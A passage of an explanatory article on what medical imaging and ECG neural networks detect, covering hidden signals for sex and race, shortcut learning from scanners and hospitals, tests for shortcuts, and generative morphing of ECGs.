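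The researchers then used the network to test a biological hypothesis. In each of a woman's cells, one of the two X chromosomes shuts down at random, which might leave a visible patchwork of light-sensitive cells in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome, so they cannot have the patchwork. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so the researchers rejected the hypothesis.

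To find the signal, the researchers slid a grey square across 120 photographs and recorded how the score changed at each position. The score changed strongly in 80% of the photographs when the square covered the area around the optic disc. In about half, it also changed when the square covered the centre of the macula, the area of sharpest vision. This test located the signal without identifying it, so the researchers had to guess which features mattered. They marked both structures in 15,000 photographs to compare their size and position, but the measurements overlapped too much to separate men from women. After inspecting hundreds of photographs, they found one difference between the sexes, in the angles between the blood vessels.

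Korot and colleagues came closer to Google's figure, with an AUC of 0.93 on UK Biobank photographs. On 252 patients from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Most of the fall came from patients with disease at the fovea, the centre of the macula. The network was right for 69.4% of them and for 85.4% of the others. Korot and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that the fovea holds part of the signal. They may be right, but the network could also have failed because it was trained on photographs of mostly healthy people.

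The same network was right about 77.0% of 714 photographs that specialists had judged too poor in quality to assess. So at least part of the signal must survive blurring or bad lighting that hides details doctors need.

Yamashita and colleagues (2020), to whom Dieck's team was replying, started from features that people can measure. In 112 young adults, they measured vessel angles, the shape of the optic disc and the colours around it. A simple statistical model then identified sex with what they call an accuracy of 77.9%. Korot and colleagues list the same figure as an AUC. The difference matters because 76 of the 112 volunteers were men, so answering "man" every time would be 68% accurate.

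In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026), Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues applied the method to 1,653 people over 40, and it scored 80.4% using 42 measurements. Women's optic discs were more oval, their vessels were closer to the fovea, and the tint around the disc was greener. In an earlier group of children, the score rose from 56.3% at an average age of 8.5 to 73.1% three years later, which suggests that sex hormones may be involved. These findings begin to supply the kind of link between signal and body that Sullivan thinks scientists need, but they do not show that the networks use these features. Dieck and colleagues evened out the colours in their photographs before training, and their network did well without the tint.

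### Teaching people what a network found

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to extract features from a network and teach them to people. They trained a network on 3,306 photographs, far fewer than Google had. Its AUC was 0.73 on photographs from a Vancouver hospital and 0.66 on a public collection.

The team drew up 14 hypotheses from pictures of the network's behaviour, for example that men's vessels have more branches. Saliency maps highlighted the optic disc and the vessels. A second program altered photographs to make the network more confident that an eye was male, and it kept adding thick tubes that looked like blood vessels.

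The researchers tested all 14 features on 100 new photographs, and nine differed significantly between men and women in the expected direction. They retested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five of the differences held up. Men's retinas had a longer network of vessels, with more branches and more junctions. Vessels also covered more of the upper outer quarter of men's retinas, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

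The second test was valuable because the differences shrank so much. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve of the same width in men and in women, with the averages $d$ standard deviations apart. The AUC for that measurement is then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the number of branches, $d$ was 1.07 in the first test and 0.27 in the second. On the first figure, someone shown one eye of each sex could find the man's 78% of the time by choosing the one with more branches, and on the second only 58%. Small samples exaggerate some differences by chance, and researchers who keep the largest ones keep the exaggerations too. Two of the five surviving hypotheses only just passed, and three of them (length, branches and junctions) measure nearly the same thing.

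Delavari and colleagues then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each person saw pairs of photographs, one of a male eye and one of a female eye, and chose the male one. Before training, both groups chose correctly about 52% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The training took about 15 minutes and included a short presentation and 50 practice pairs with the answers. Afterwards the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the novices 66.2%, so the ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage.

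The study had no comparison group that practised with answers but without the presentation, so some of the improvement may have come from practice rather than from the network's features. Both groups did better during practice (74% and 80%) than in the test that followed.

Choosing the male eye from a pair is the task that an AUC describes, so people's scores and networks' scores are comparable. Chance is 0.50, people reached 0.66 and Google's network 0.97. People had gained 0.16 of a possible 0.47, or about a third. Equal steps in AUC are not equal steps in signal, however, because each additional hundredth near 1 requires a much stronger signal. Solving the formula above for $d$ gives a fairer comparison:

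| | AUC | Separation, in standard deviations | Share of Google's |
|---|---|---|---|
| People after training | 0.66 | 0.58 | 22% |
| Network behind the lessons | 0.73 | 0.86 | 32% |
| 42 measurements, if 80.4% is an AUC | 0.80 | 1.21 | 46% |
| Google's network | 0.97 | 2.66 | 100% |

People have therefore still not learned between two-thirds and four-fifths of the signal. These figures are rough because the photographs and patients differed between studies. According to the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute, Ipek Oruç, who led the work, also takes the gap between 66% and 100% to mean that more differences remain undiscovered. The network score of 0.97 is better evidence for this than the gap to 100%, because no network has shown that a perfect score is possible.

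Other attempts at teaching have done worse. In an online quiz by Dieck and colleagues, 210 people averaged 54% after learning to judge the angle between two veins. They saw one photograph at a time, which is harder than choosing between two, as participants did in Vancouver. Adjusted for that difference, the Vancouver result would still be higher, at about 61%.

The Vancouver team has since studied eyes damaged by diabetes. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), the team matched men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease, and trained a network that predicted sex with an AUC of 0.75. Its saliency maps marked the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The team suggests that the disease may threaten different parts of the eye in each sex, but has not yet tested this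 hypothesis in the two rounds that eliminated nine of its fourteen earlier ones.

### Race in chest X-rays

A hidden signal for sex in a retinal photograph does little harm, because doctors already know their patients' sex, but a hidden signal for race could do more. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that networks wrongly classified Black patients as healthy more often than white patients. The networks received only the X-rays, and radiologists generally believed that an X-ray does not reveal a patient's race.

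Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social rather than a biological category. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the networks reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, and 0.91 to 0.98 when the team tested each network on the other collections. The networks also predicted race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81). An earlier attempt by another group, with 1,296 patients, had reached only 0.66, and Gichoya and colleagues suggest that its training method may have been the reason.

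The researchers then looked for an ordinary explanation by testing how well other information about the patients predicts race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and breast density together with age gave 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, diagnoses and body size reached only 0.65. Bone density differs on average between Black and white Americans, so the researchers flattened the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone shows up. The AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95. It was also about 0.95 among patients with no sign of disease.

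These tests make it unlikely that any one of the recorded facts explains the result. They are less convincing at ruling out body build, because an X-ray shows build in far more detail than a body-mass index does. Differences in disease rates may also have contributed, since the AUC dropped to 0.75 when the team trained a network on patients with equal rates of disease across races. A smaller training set might account for some of that drop.

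The most striking experiments filtered the images. The Fourier transform breaks an image into waves, with long waves for broad shapes and short ones for edges and texture, and places the long waves near the centre. The team erased everything outside a central circle to keep only the broad shapes, or everything inside it to keep only the fine detail, then turned the result back into a picture and trained a new network on it. Networks trained on broad shapes alone performed much worse only when the circle was about 10 units across and the picture was badly blurred. Performance on fine detail alone stayed high until the erased circle was 100 units across, by which point the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray.

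The AUC stayed above 0.95 for images shrunk to as little as 160 by 160 pixels, and even 4 by 4 pixels gave better results than guessing. In *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues cut each X-ray into nine squares. Whichever square they removed, networks trained on the other eight had AUCs of 0.90 or 0.91 for distinguishing white patients from the rest. For networks trained on a single square, the AUC ranged from 0.60 for the middle of the bottom row to 0.88 for the middle of the top row.

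For the filters and the squares, the researchers trained new networks on the altered images, so a high score means that the remaining part of the image still contains information about race. For blur and noise, they altered only the test images. The existing network's AUC fell to between 0.64 and 0.72 on blurred images and between 0.74 and 0.80 on noisy ones, but a network trained on blurred images might have done better.

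Ablation worked well on Thompson's circuit because most of its cells turned out not to matter. It fails on X-rays because almost every part of the image contains the signal, so removing one part leaves plenty in the others. Gichoya and colleagues established that the signal exists and is spread across the image at both coarse and fine scales, but they could not determine what it is.

### Shades of grey and machine settings

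Some of the signal may be unrelated to anatomy. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced 298,827 chest X-rays to counts of how many pixels had each shade of grey. This discarded every shape in the images, but models could still predict race from the counts better than chance.

The shades of grey in a chest X-ray depend on the patient's body, the machine and how staff use it. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that differences in how the images are taken affect how well networks recognise race, and that correcting for them made underdiagnosis less unequal. One of the most important differences is the view, which includes whether the X-rays pass through the patient from front to back or from back to front. Hospitals often use the front-to-back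 view for patients too ill to stand. If one group of patients more often arrives severely ill, the view becomes a clue to race.

Gichoya and colleagues had argued against explanations of this kind, partly because their networks worked across hospitals. But external validation can only expose practices that differ between hospitals. If American hospitals share a practice, a network that relies on it will pass. The same weakness affects any test for shortcuts, including more obvious shortcuts such as hospital markings on the film.

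*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, both at the hospital that supplied the training data and at others. They were much worse at predicting race, and what success they had seemed to come from known differences between the groups of patients. A hidden signal for race is therefore not equally strong in every kind of medical image. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn race or ethnicity without images, from vital signs alone.

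### Whether networks use race to diagnose

Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease, froze its weights and replaced only the last layer with one that predicted race. The new layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, so the frozen layers contained information about race. The experiment could not show whether the diagnoses depended on this information, because a network can contain information about race without using it to detect disease.

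There is some reason to doubt that the diagnostic networks used race to make their diagnoses. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe how Ben Glocker and colleagues compared such networks with one trained on everyday photographs. That network had never learned to diagnose anything, but its internal numbers contained about as much information about race. The differences in underdiagnosis also tended to disappear once researchers adjusted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

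The evidence is more worrying for foundation models, large networks that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, examined one using 127,118 X-rays and found larger differences between groups than in an ordinary diagnostic network, along with unequal accuracy. According to MIT News (2024), a study of many networks found that those best at predicting race, sex or age also had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. This correlation is consistent with the networks using race as a shortcut, but some other property of the networks could cause both the better predictions and the larger gaps.

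Sutariya and Petersen tried to remove the signal of race from X-rays. They trained networks to diagnose disease from X-rays in one American collection and tested them on another, using only frontal views and one image per patient to avoid known sources of bias. With unaltered images, they could predict race from the networks' internal numbers with an AUC of 0.62 on the second collection. Cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for race to 0.59, while diagnostic performance fell only from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race to 0.57, but diagnostic performance fell to 0.70.

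Networks that contained less information about race were not consistently fairer. On the second collection, the average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups was 0.078 with unaltered images and 0.068 with cropping. Blacking out the surroundings left the least information about race in the networks, but the gap was 0.079. On the collection used for training, cropping made the gap slightly larger. Developers therefore cannot assume that hiding race from a network will make it equally accurate across groups. Gichoya and colleagues recommend measuring performance separately by race, sex and age. A hospital can do this without knowing what the signal is, provided it has recorded those facts about its patients.

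## Systems that scored well by reading the wrong signal

Scanners, clinics and technicians leave traces in the data, and a network can score well by using these traces without detecting the disease. A hospital that records its patients' race can measure a network's accuracy for each race, but it can't do this for a fact that nobody thought to record.

### How a shortcut arises

Suppose a hospital has two X-ray machines. Staff wheel machine A to patients too ill to leave their beds, while machine B stays in the outpatient clinic. Of 1,000 people with a disease, 900 are X-rayed on machine A and 100 on machine B. For 1,000 people without it, the numbers are reversed. Each machine leaves a slightly different texture in its images, too faint for anyone to see.

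A network that detects only the machine, and classifies everyone from machine A as ill, is right for 1,800 of the 2,000 people, or 90%. Its AUC is also 0.90. In 81% of the pairs of one ill and one healthy person, the ill one comes from machine A and the healthy one from machine B, so the network ranks them correctly. In another 18%, both come from the same machine and get the same score, which counts as half correct and adds 9 percentage points.

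Training can encourage a network to read the wrong signal. A network that gives everyone a 50% chance of being ill has an average loss of 0.69. If it instead gives 90% to people scanned on machine A and 10% to people scanned on machine B, and these match the actual rates of illness, the loss falls to 0.33. A texture that appears in every image from a machine may also be easier to learn than a disease that looks different in each patient.

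Testing the system on held-out patients doesn't reveal the problem, because they come from the same hospital, where nine in ten ill patients had their X-ray on machine A. Testing more of the hospital's patients would make the 90% figure more precise but just as misleading.

At a hospital that has only machine A, the network gives every patient the same score, so its AUC drops to 0.5. At a hospital that uses the two machines for the opposite groups of patients, the AUC would be 0.10, far worse than guessing. The original hospital could have found the fault by testing the network only on patients from machine A, where the AUC would also have been 0.5, but someone would first have had to suspect the machines.

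### Recognising the hospital

Something similar happened with real X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients, and its pneumonia labels included cases where the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

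A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out patients from both hospitals combined, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana. Its AUC was also only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The combined score was higher because AUC compares ill patients with healthy ones, and most of those pairs had an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

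Another network, trained to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from those two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Cropping out the token would have done little to hide the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

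None of this proved that the pneumonia network used the hospital to make its predictions, so Zech and colleagues tested it with five groups of 20,000 patients, each drawn half from one hospital and half from the other. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every group but varied how unevenly the cases were split between the hospitals. They trained a network on each group.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
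|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks scored on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied their training data. This is strong evidence that they were using the hospital as a signal. The evidence that they became worse elsewhere is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the margins of error there overlap. The original pooled network scored higher in Indiana than networks trained at one hospital, which had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756. Its main fault was that its score at its training hospitals made it look much better than it was.

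Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the risk. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly classified all 6,254 portable X-rays in a test set as coming from either an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the department could help predict the diagnosis. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

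COVID-19 created the extreme case of the two-machine problem. Early in the pandemic there were few X-rays of patients with the disease, so developers often took these from one collection and X-rays of people without it from another. If the collections don't overlap, a network can achieve a perfect AUC of 1 just by recognising which collection each X-ray came from. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where researchers studied the problem, calls this "worst-case confounding".

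In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a network like those in dozens of published studies. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they produced hundreds of variants by making small changes to it. The networks performed worse on new datasets, so the researchers used saliency maps and similar tools to look for the cause. They found that the networks relied on confounding factors, such as marks on the image, rather than signs of disease.

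### Predicting who drinks beer

Researchers can also look for shortcuts without going to another hospital, by training a network to predict something the images should not reveal. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling did this in 2024 with knee X-rays from a large American arthritis study. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that their networks predicted with surprising accuracy whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans.

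Researchers found that neural networks could predict from knee X-rays whether patients ate beans, although nobody thinks that eating beans leaves a mark on the knee. The networks often relied on differences in X-ray equipment or markers of the clinic, and diet could easily vary between clinics too. They could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Removing such clues made little difference. Hill, one of the researchers, said that a network prevented from learning one clue "will instead learn another it previously ignored".

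An implausible label works as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. If a network can predict beer drinking from a set of X-rays, a similar score when predicting a disease from the same X-rays is poor evidence that it is detecting the disease. The ECG network's team ran a placebo test with a similar aim.

Predicting beer drinking from knee images may not be entirely implausible, because age, sex and weight affect both what people drink and how their knees look. This weakness in the control doesn't matter much if the aim is only to show how well a network can predict by indirect routes, since it can use the same routes to predict a disease.

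More seriously, the control can miss a shortcut. Suppose that beer drinkers in the two-machine hospital were equally common among patients from both machines. A network that detected only the machine would have an AUC of 0.5 for beer and 0.90 for the disease. Researchers might wrongly conclude that the images contained no shortcuts because they had picked a label unrelated to the machines. A failed control is therefore more informative than a passed one, and a good control label should vary between machines and clinics about as much as the disease does.

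### When people know what the signal should be

Materials scientists have an advantage over doctors here, because physics often tells them which part of a measurement matters. When X-rays hit a crystal, they reflect off its layers of atoms, and the reflections reinforce one another only at angles $\theta$ that satisfy

$$n\lambda = 2d\sin\theta$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $d$ is the distance between layers and $n$ is a whole number. These Bragg reflections form bright rings or spots. Their positions identify the crystal structures in a sample, and their brightness shows how much of each is present.

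A group at Case Western Reserve University, led by Redad Mehdi, used such patterns to estimate the proportions of two crystal structures in a titanium alloy. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes the results, which appeared in *Communications Materials* in October 2026. The group started with two networks already trained on everyday photographs. They trained one of them further on simulated diffraction patterns, a technique Yue, Mehdi and colleagues had explored in *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*. They then trained both networks on the same 250 patterns from real experiments.

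The two networks were about equally accurate in ordinary tests. Robustness tests and maps of what each network responded to showed that the network trained on simulations used the Bragg reflections, while the other used background texture and pixel noise. This is another case of underspecification, but it suggests a remedy, since the simulations gave the first network many examples in which the physics determined the answer.

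Noise could predict an alloy's composition if, for instance, the laboratory measured similar samples in the same session. But a saliency map that marks the background doesn't prove a fault. *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that distinguishes two crystals from their diffraction patterns. For one simulated pattern, the saliency map marked an area without bright spots. An empty area can be good evidence if the other crystal would have produced a spot there.

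Maps can also be falsely reassuring. *Mask of Truth*, a study that covered up parts of medical images, found that a network detecting glaucoma in retinal photographs could use the right region but the wrong feature. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) question the assumption that a marked feature must contain information about the label, since a map might also mark a feature because it is visually striking or new to the network. They test this by adding faint watermarks to images. In one version the watermarks depend on the label, and in another they are only noise.

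### False alarms in a search for life

*AI labels a lot of stuff as alien life* (Paul, 2026), a news report from July 2026, described an AI that kept finding signs of life where there were none. The study behind it, *Can AI Detect Life?* (Gupta and Adami, 2026), used Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves and evolve. It included no alien samples or chemical measurements.

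Each program in the study was a string of nine instructions from a set of 26, written as letters. Researchers had already searched all 5.4 trillion possible strings and found 36,171 that could reproduce. Gupta and Adami trained a network to tell these replicators from an equal number of other strings chosen at random. It correctly classified 99.97% of 7,236 held-out strings. Its only errors were two non-replicators that it labeled as replicators.

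They then searched for strings that the network would misclassify as replicators. Their program started with a string, repeatedly changed one letter at random, and kept each change that raised the network's confidence that the string was a replicator. All 1,560 searches reached 100% confidence, typically within 150 attempted changes, and none of the final strings could reproduce. Most differed from the nearest true replicator by three or four letters. Other types of model failed in much the same way.

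The network had apparently learned roughly what replicators look like, which was enough because random strings hardly ever resemble them. The non-replicators in the held-out test were also random strings, so almost none were near misses. Unlike the scanner, this resemblance has something to do with being a replicator, but in both cases an inadequate pattern was enough to score well because the test examples were drawn the same way as the training examples.

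Even without the search, the test result was less impressive than it looked. The network raised two false alarms among 3,618 non-replicators, or about one in 1,800. At that rate, it would raise some 3 billion false alarms over all possible strings to find 36,171 replicators. Two errors are too few for a precise estimate, but even a rate eight times lower would mean hundreds of millions of false alarms.

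The headline goes further than the study. Instruments that might fly on a space mission measure the chemical fragments of a sample, and models trained on such data from Earth have separated living from non-living sources with nearly 98% accuracy. Gupta and Adami say their experiment can only suggest a weakness in those models, because they have not tried to fool one. Also, nobody will have altered a Martian rock step by step to raise its score. However, a mission that measured thousands of rocks and announced the highest score would still be selecting for false alarms, though less strongly, much as the search for an oscillator selected a radio.

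### Telling a shortcut from a real signal

Gupta and Adami could identify every false alarm because they had a complete list of replicators, and Mehdi's group knew what a Bragg reflection was. For many medical signals, researchers have neither a complete list of correct answers nor comparable knowledge of what a system may be detecting.

Suppose one network detects a faint sign of heart disease in an ECG, while another detects the recording machine that a hospital uses for its sickest patients. Both have an AUC of 0.90 on a held-out test. A cardiologist sees nothing unusual in the traces, and the saliency maps highlight parts of them that nobody can interpret. An invisible change to the traces might fool either network, since real signals can be fragile too. None of these results shows which network detects the disease.

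The most direct way to tell the two networks apart is to record the same people, say 200 of them, on both machines on the same day. The first network's scores should hardly change, while the second network's will change for nearly everyone. Nobody needs to see the signal to run this test. Researchers who have only old records can do something similar by choosing patients so that the disease is equally common on both machines, as Zech and colleagues did with hospitals.

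These tests can only check clues that someone already suspects. Matching patients by machine won't reveal that a network relies on the technician or the time of day, and the knee X-rays show how many clues there may be. A network may also encode a suspected clue without using it, as with race. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* addresses this problem for attributes such as a patient's age. Its method measures how strongly models encode the attribute and checks whether stronger encoding goes with less fair results.

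External validation can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that shortcuts may keep working in new hospitals. A poor score doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut, because the new patients may be harder to rank.

Covering part of an image is a good way to check for shortcuts when doctors know where the disease should be. A network that still finds pneumonia with the lungs blacked out is probably using something else. *Mask of Truth* found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays this way, but no sign of them in the scores for glaucoma. When nobody knows where a signal should be, a good score from an unexpected region could come from a shortcut or equally from a real signal that nobody had noticed.

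Researchers can also add the disease instead of removing the clue. The program *RoentMod* adds signs of one disease to a clear chest X-ray. When existing networks were tested on these edited X-rays, they also predicted a higher chance of other diseases, which suggests that they used one disease as a clue to another. But researchers can check the program only for diseases that radiologists know how to see.

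None of these tests is enough on its own for a signal people cannot perceive. A network that passes several tests that could fail in different ways deserves more confidence than one that only has a high score. Yet *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review of research from 2010 to 2024, found that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

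### Shortcuts that work everywhere

A shortcut might work at every hospital, although *SHORTKIT-ML* defines shortcuts partly by their instability when the data change. Hospitals everywhere use portable scanners for patients who can't stand, and those patients are more likely to have pneumonia. A manager who wants to predict how many beds the hospital will need next week could use a network that detects portable scanners, and would have no reason to care that it doesn't use the lungs.

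The same network is much less useful to a doctor making a diagnosis. The doctor already knows the patient was too ill to stand. If she treats the network's score as independent evidence, she counts that fact twice.

Zech and colleagues give a worse example, a network meant to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so the tube appears in many X-rays labelled with the disease. If 80 of 100 such X-rays in a hospital's archive show a tube, a network that detects only tubes finds 80% of the cases. It may do as well in other hospitals' archives, because doctors there use tubes too. But it would find no cases in an emergency department, where patients arrive before anyone has treated them.

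## Turning a model's hidden signal into something people can see

A doctor who knew that a network was detecting chest tubes would know not to rely on it in an emergency department. Obermeyer, Schubert, Ross, Mullainathan and Lingman wanted cardiologists to understand their ECG network in the same way. They measured how well it predicted sudden cardiac death, then built a second network to draw what the first one was responding to.

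### What a 7% risk means

An implantable defibrillator can detect a lethal heart rhythm and stop it with a shock. Doctors decide who should have one mainly by using ultrasound to measure the left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that is pumped out with each beat. Many people who die suddenly had a normal LVEF or never had it measured, and most of the defibrillators that doctors implant based on LVEF never fire, as Obermeyer told Scientific American.

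The team's Swedish collection contained 441,614 ECGs. According to Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026), the final test used 119,541 of them, from 35,885 patients under 80, and the network had an AUC of 0.872. The network classed 2.2% of the sample as high-risk, and this group had a yearly sudden death rate of 7.0%. The 1.9% of the sample with reduced LVEF had a rate of 4.6%.

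Of 1,000 people flagged by the network, about 70 would die suddenly within a year, compared with 46 of 1,000 people with reduced LVEF. A health system would need ECGs from about 45,000 people to find 1,000 to flag. These numbers are approximate because the team scored individual ECGs rather than patients, and the average patient in the test had more than three.

Only about 139 of the 1,000 would have a known reduced LVEF. The other 861 would include many people whose LVEF nobody had measured, so they would not all be people the ultrasound had missed. But the network also found a high-risk group among people with a normal LVEF. Within a year, 6.4% of that group died suddenly, a higher rate than among people with reduced LVEF.

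Flagged patients who already had defibrillators were 54.4% less likely to die suddenly than expected. If the devices caused the whole difference, giving them to all 1,000 people would prevent about 38 of the 70 deaths in the first year, or one for every 26 implants. However, doctors had chosen who received a defibrillator, so these patients may have differed from the others in ways the records don't show. The team partly checked its method by applying the same calculation to patients with reduced LVEF, and the result was close to that of randomised trials, according to the journal's *Peer Review File* of referees' reports and authors' replies.

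The network still misses most sudden deaths. In the version the referees read, its high-risk group included about 20% of the ECGs followed by sudden death within a year, while reduced LVEF identified about 18%.

### The locked test set and the placebo test

The team trained the first version of the network on 30% of the patients and used another 30% for all the results in the submitted manuscript. It kept the remaining 40% in a lockbox. The team planned to retrain the network on the other 60% and then freeze it before opening the lockbox. It warned the editor that the results might change and said it would understand if the journal then reconsidered.

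The AUC rose from 0.837 to 0.872, possibly because of the larger training set. When researchers have tuned a model to their test data, even by accident, its score usually drops on new patients, much as most of the differences between men's and women's retinas shrank in the Vancouver team's second test. However, a lockbox, like other held-out tests, is poor at exposing shortcuts.

The tests abroad are more useful for that purpose. In the American test, the AUC of 0.82 measured how well the network predicted two dangerous heart rhythms, ventricular fibrillation and ventricular tachycardia. Among the riskiest 2.2% of ECGs in that test, 29.1% came from patients who had one of these rhythms within a year, compared with 3.8% of all ECGs. In a Taiwanese hospital registry, the network distinguished people who later had a cardiac arrest caused by such a rhythm from those who did not, with an AUC of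 0.767.

One referee thought these comparisons were "forced" and suggested moving or removing some of them. The American records covered heart rhythms rather than deaths, and the Taiwanese patients had all come to an emergency department, so neither group resembled the Swedish one. The authors kept the tests in the main paper because every measure of sudden cardiac death has flaws. Death certificates can give the wrong cause, hospitals fail to record some rhythms, and detailed case investigations cover few people. A network that predicts all three outcomes is less likely to depend on a flaw in one of them. This is a good reason to keep the tests, but it does not make the three AUCs comparable.

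Another referee asked how a hospital abroad would decide whom to flag. When the authors applied the Swedish cut-off to the American ECGs, the earlier version of the network flagged 22.6% of them, compared with 1.8% in Sweden. About 11% of the flagged American ECGs came from patients who had a dangerous rhythm within a year. The flagged patients were still at higher risk, but a hospital that copied the cut-off could have had more than ten times as many patients to follow up as it expected.

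The placebo test checked whether the network was predicting sudden death simply by recognising people who are very ill. If it were, it would also predict cardiac arrests that do not start with a dangerous rhythm, which a defibrillator cannot prevent. For these arrests, the AUC in the referees' version was only 0.585, significantly lower than for arrests caused by a dangerous rhythm. The margin of error ran from 0.545 to 0.662, above the 0.5 expected from chance, so the score probably does reflect general ill health a little. The test also can't rule out a shortcut that is specific to rhythm problems, such as a type of ECG machine that only the cardiology ward uses.

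A referee noticed that among the Swedish patients with the highest scores, sudden deaths rose more steeply than recorded dangerous rhythms, which could mean that the network was finding deaths no defibrillator could prevent. The authors replied that these patients may have died before anyone could record the rhythm. Their simulation showed that about 10% less testing among the riskiest tenth of patients would be enough to produce the pattern. This makes their explanation possible, but it is not evidence that doctors tested these patients less, and the authors agreed to mention both possibilities in the paper.

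### Why saliency maps were not enough

The team did more than make a saliency map. Researchers had known for years that these maps can mislead. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that shows what a network has learned should change completely when the learning is gone. The simplest methods passed this test, but some popular ones produced almost the same map as before. Those maps mostly traced the edges of objects in the photograph, which can be found without the network.

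In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested whether maps from seven methods marked the areas that radiologists had outlined on chest X-rays with ten kinds of abnormality. All seven methods did worse than a benchmark radiologist, especially on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes. This is a good reason not to show such maps to doctors as pictures of the disease. It is less clear evidence that the maps misrepresent the network, since an accurate map of a network that relied on a chest tube would mark the tube instead of the disease.

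Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the ECG study, had run into further problems in an earlier project with the economist Jens Ludwig, *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024). They trained a network to estimate people's ages from police mug shots, because age is a signal everyone can see. The saliency map highlighted nearly the whole face. This was accurate, since age affects nearly every part of a face, but nobody could have learned what ageing looks like from the map.

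A more selective map, like the one for the ECGs, would still have shown only where to look, not what to look for. A cardiologist who sees an odd wave in a trace can sketch it for a colleague, and the ECG team wanted the machine to produce something similar.

### How morphing works

Generative morphing gradually changes a real example until a network gives it a different score, so that people can watch what changes. Directly adjusting each of an ECG's 60,000 voltages in whichever direction raises the risk score usually fails, because the score can rise a great deal without any change that makes sense to a person. Adversarial examples work for the same reason. When Ludwig and Mullainathan tried the same method on a mug shot, the predicted age went up but the picture stopped looking like a real face.

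The changes therefore have to stay within the range of realistic examples, which requires a second network. The ECG team's published code, *ECG-SCD*, uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress examples and rebuild them. In outline, the method has five steps:

1. **Train the generator.** One half of the autoencoder compresses an ECG into a short list of numbers, $z$. The other half, $G$, turns the list back into a trace. Training rewards traces that match the originals and arranges the lists so that similar ones produce similar traces.
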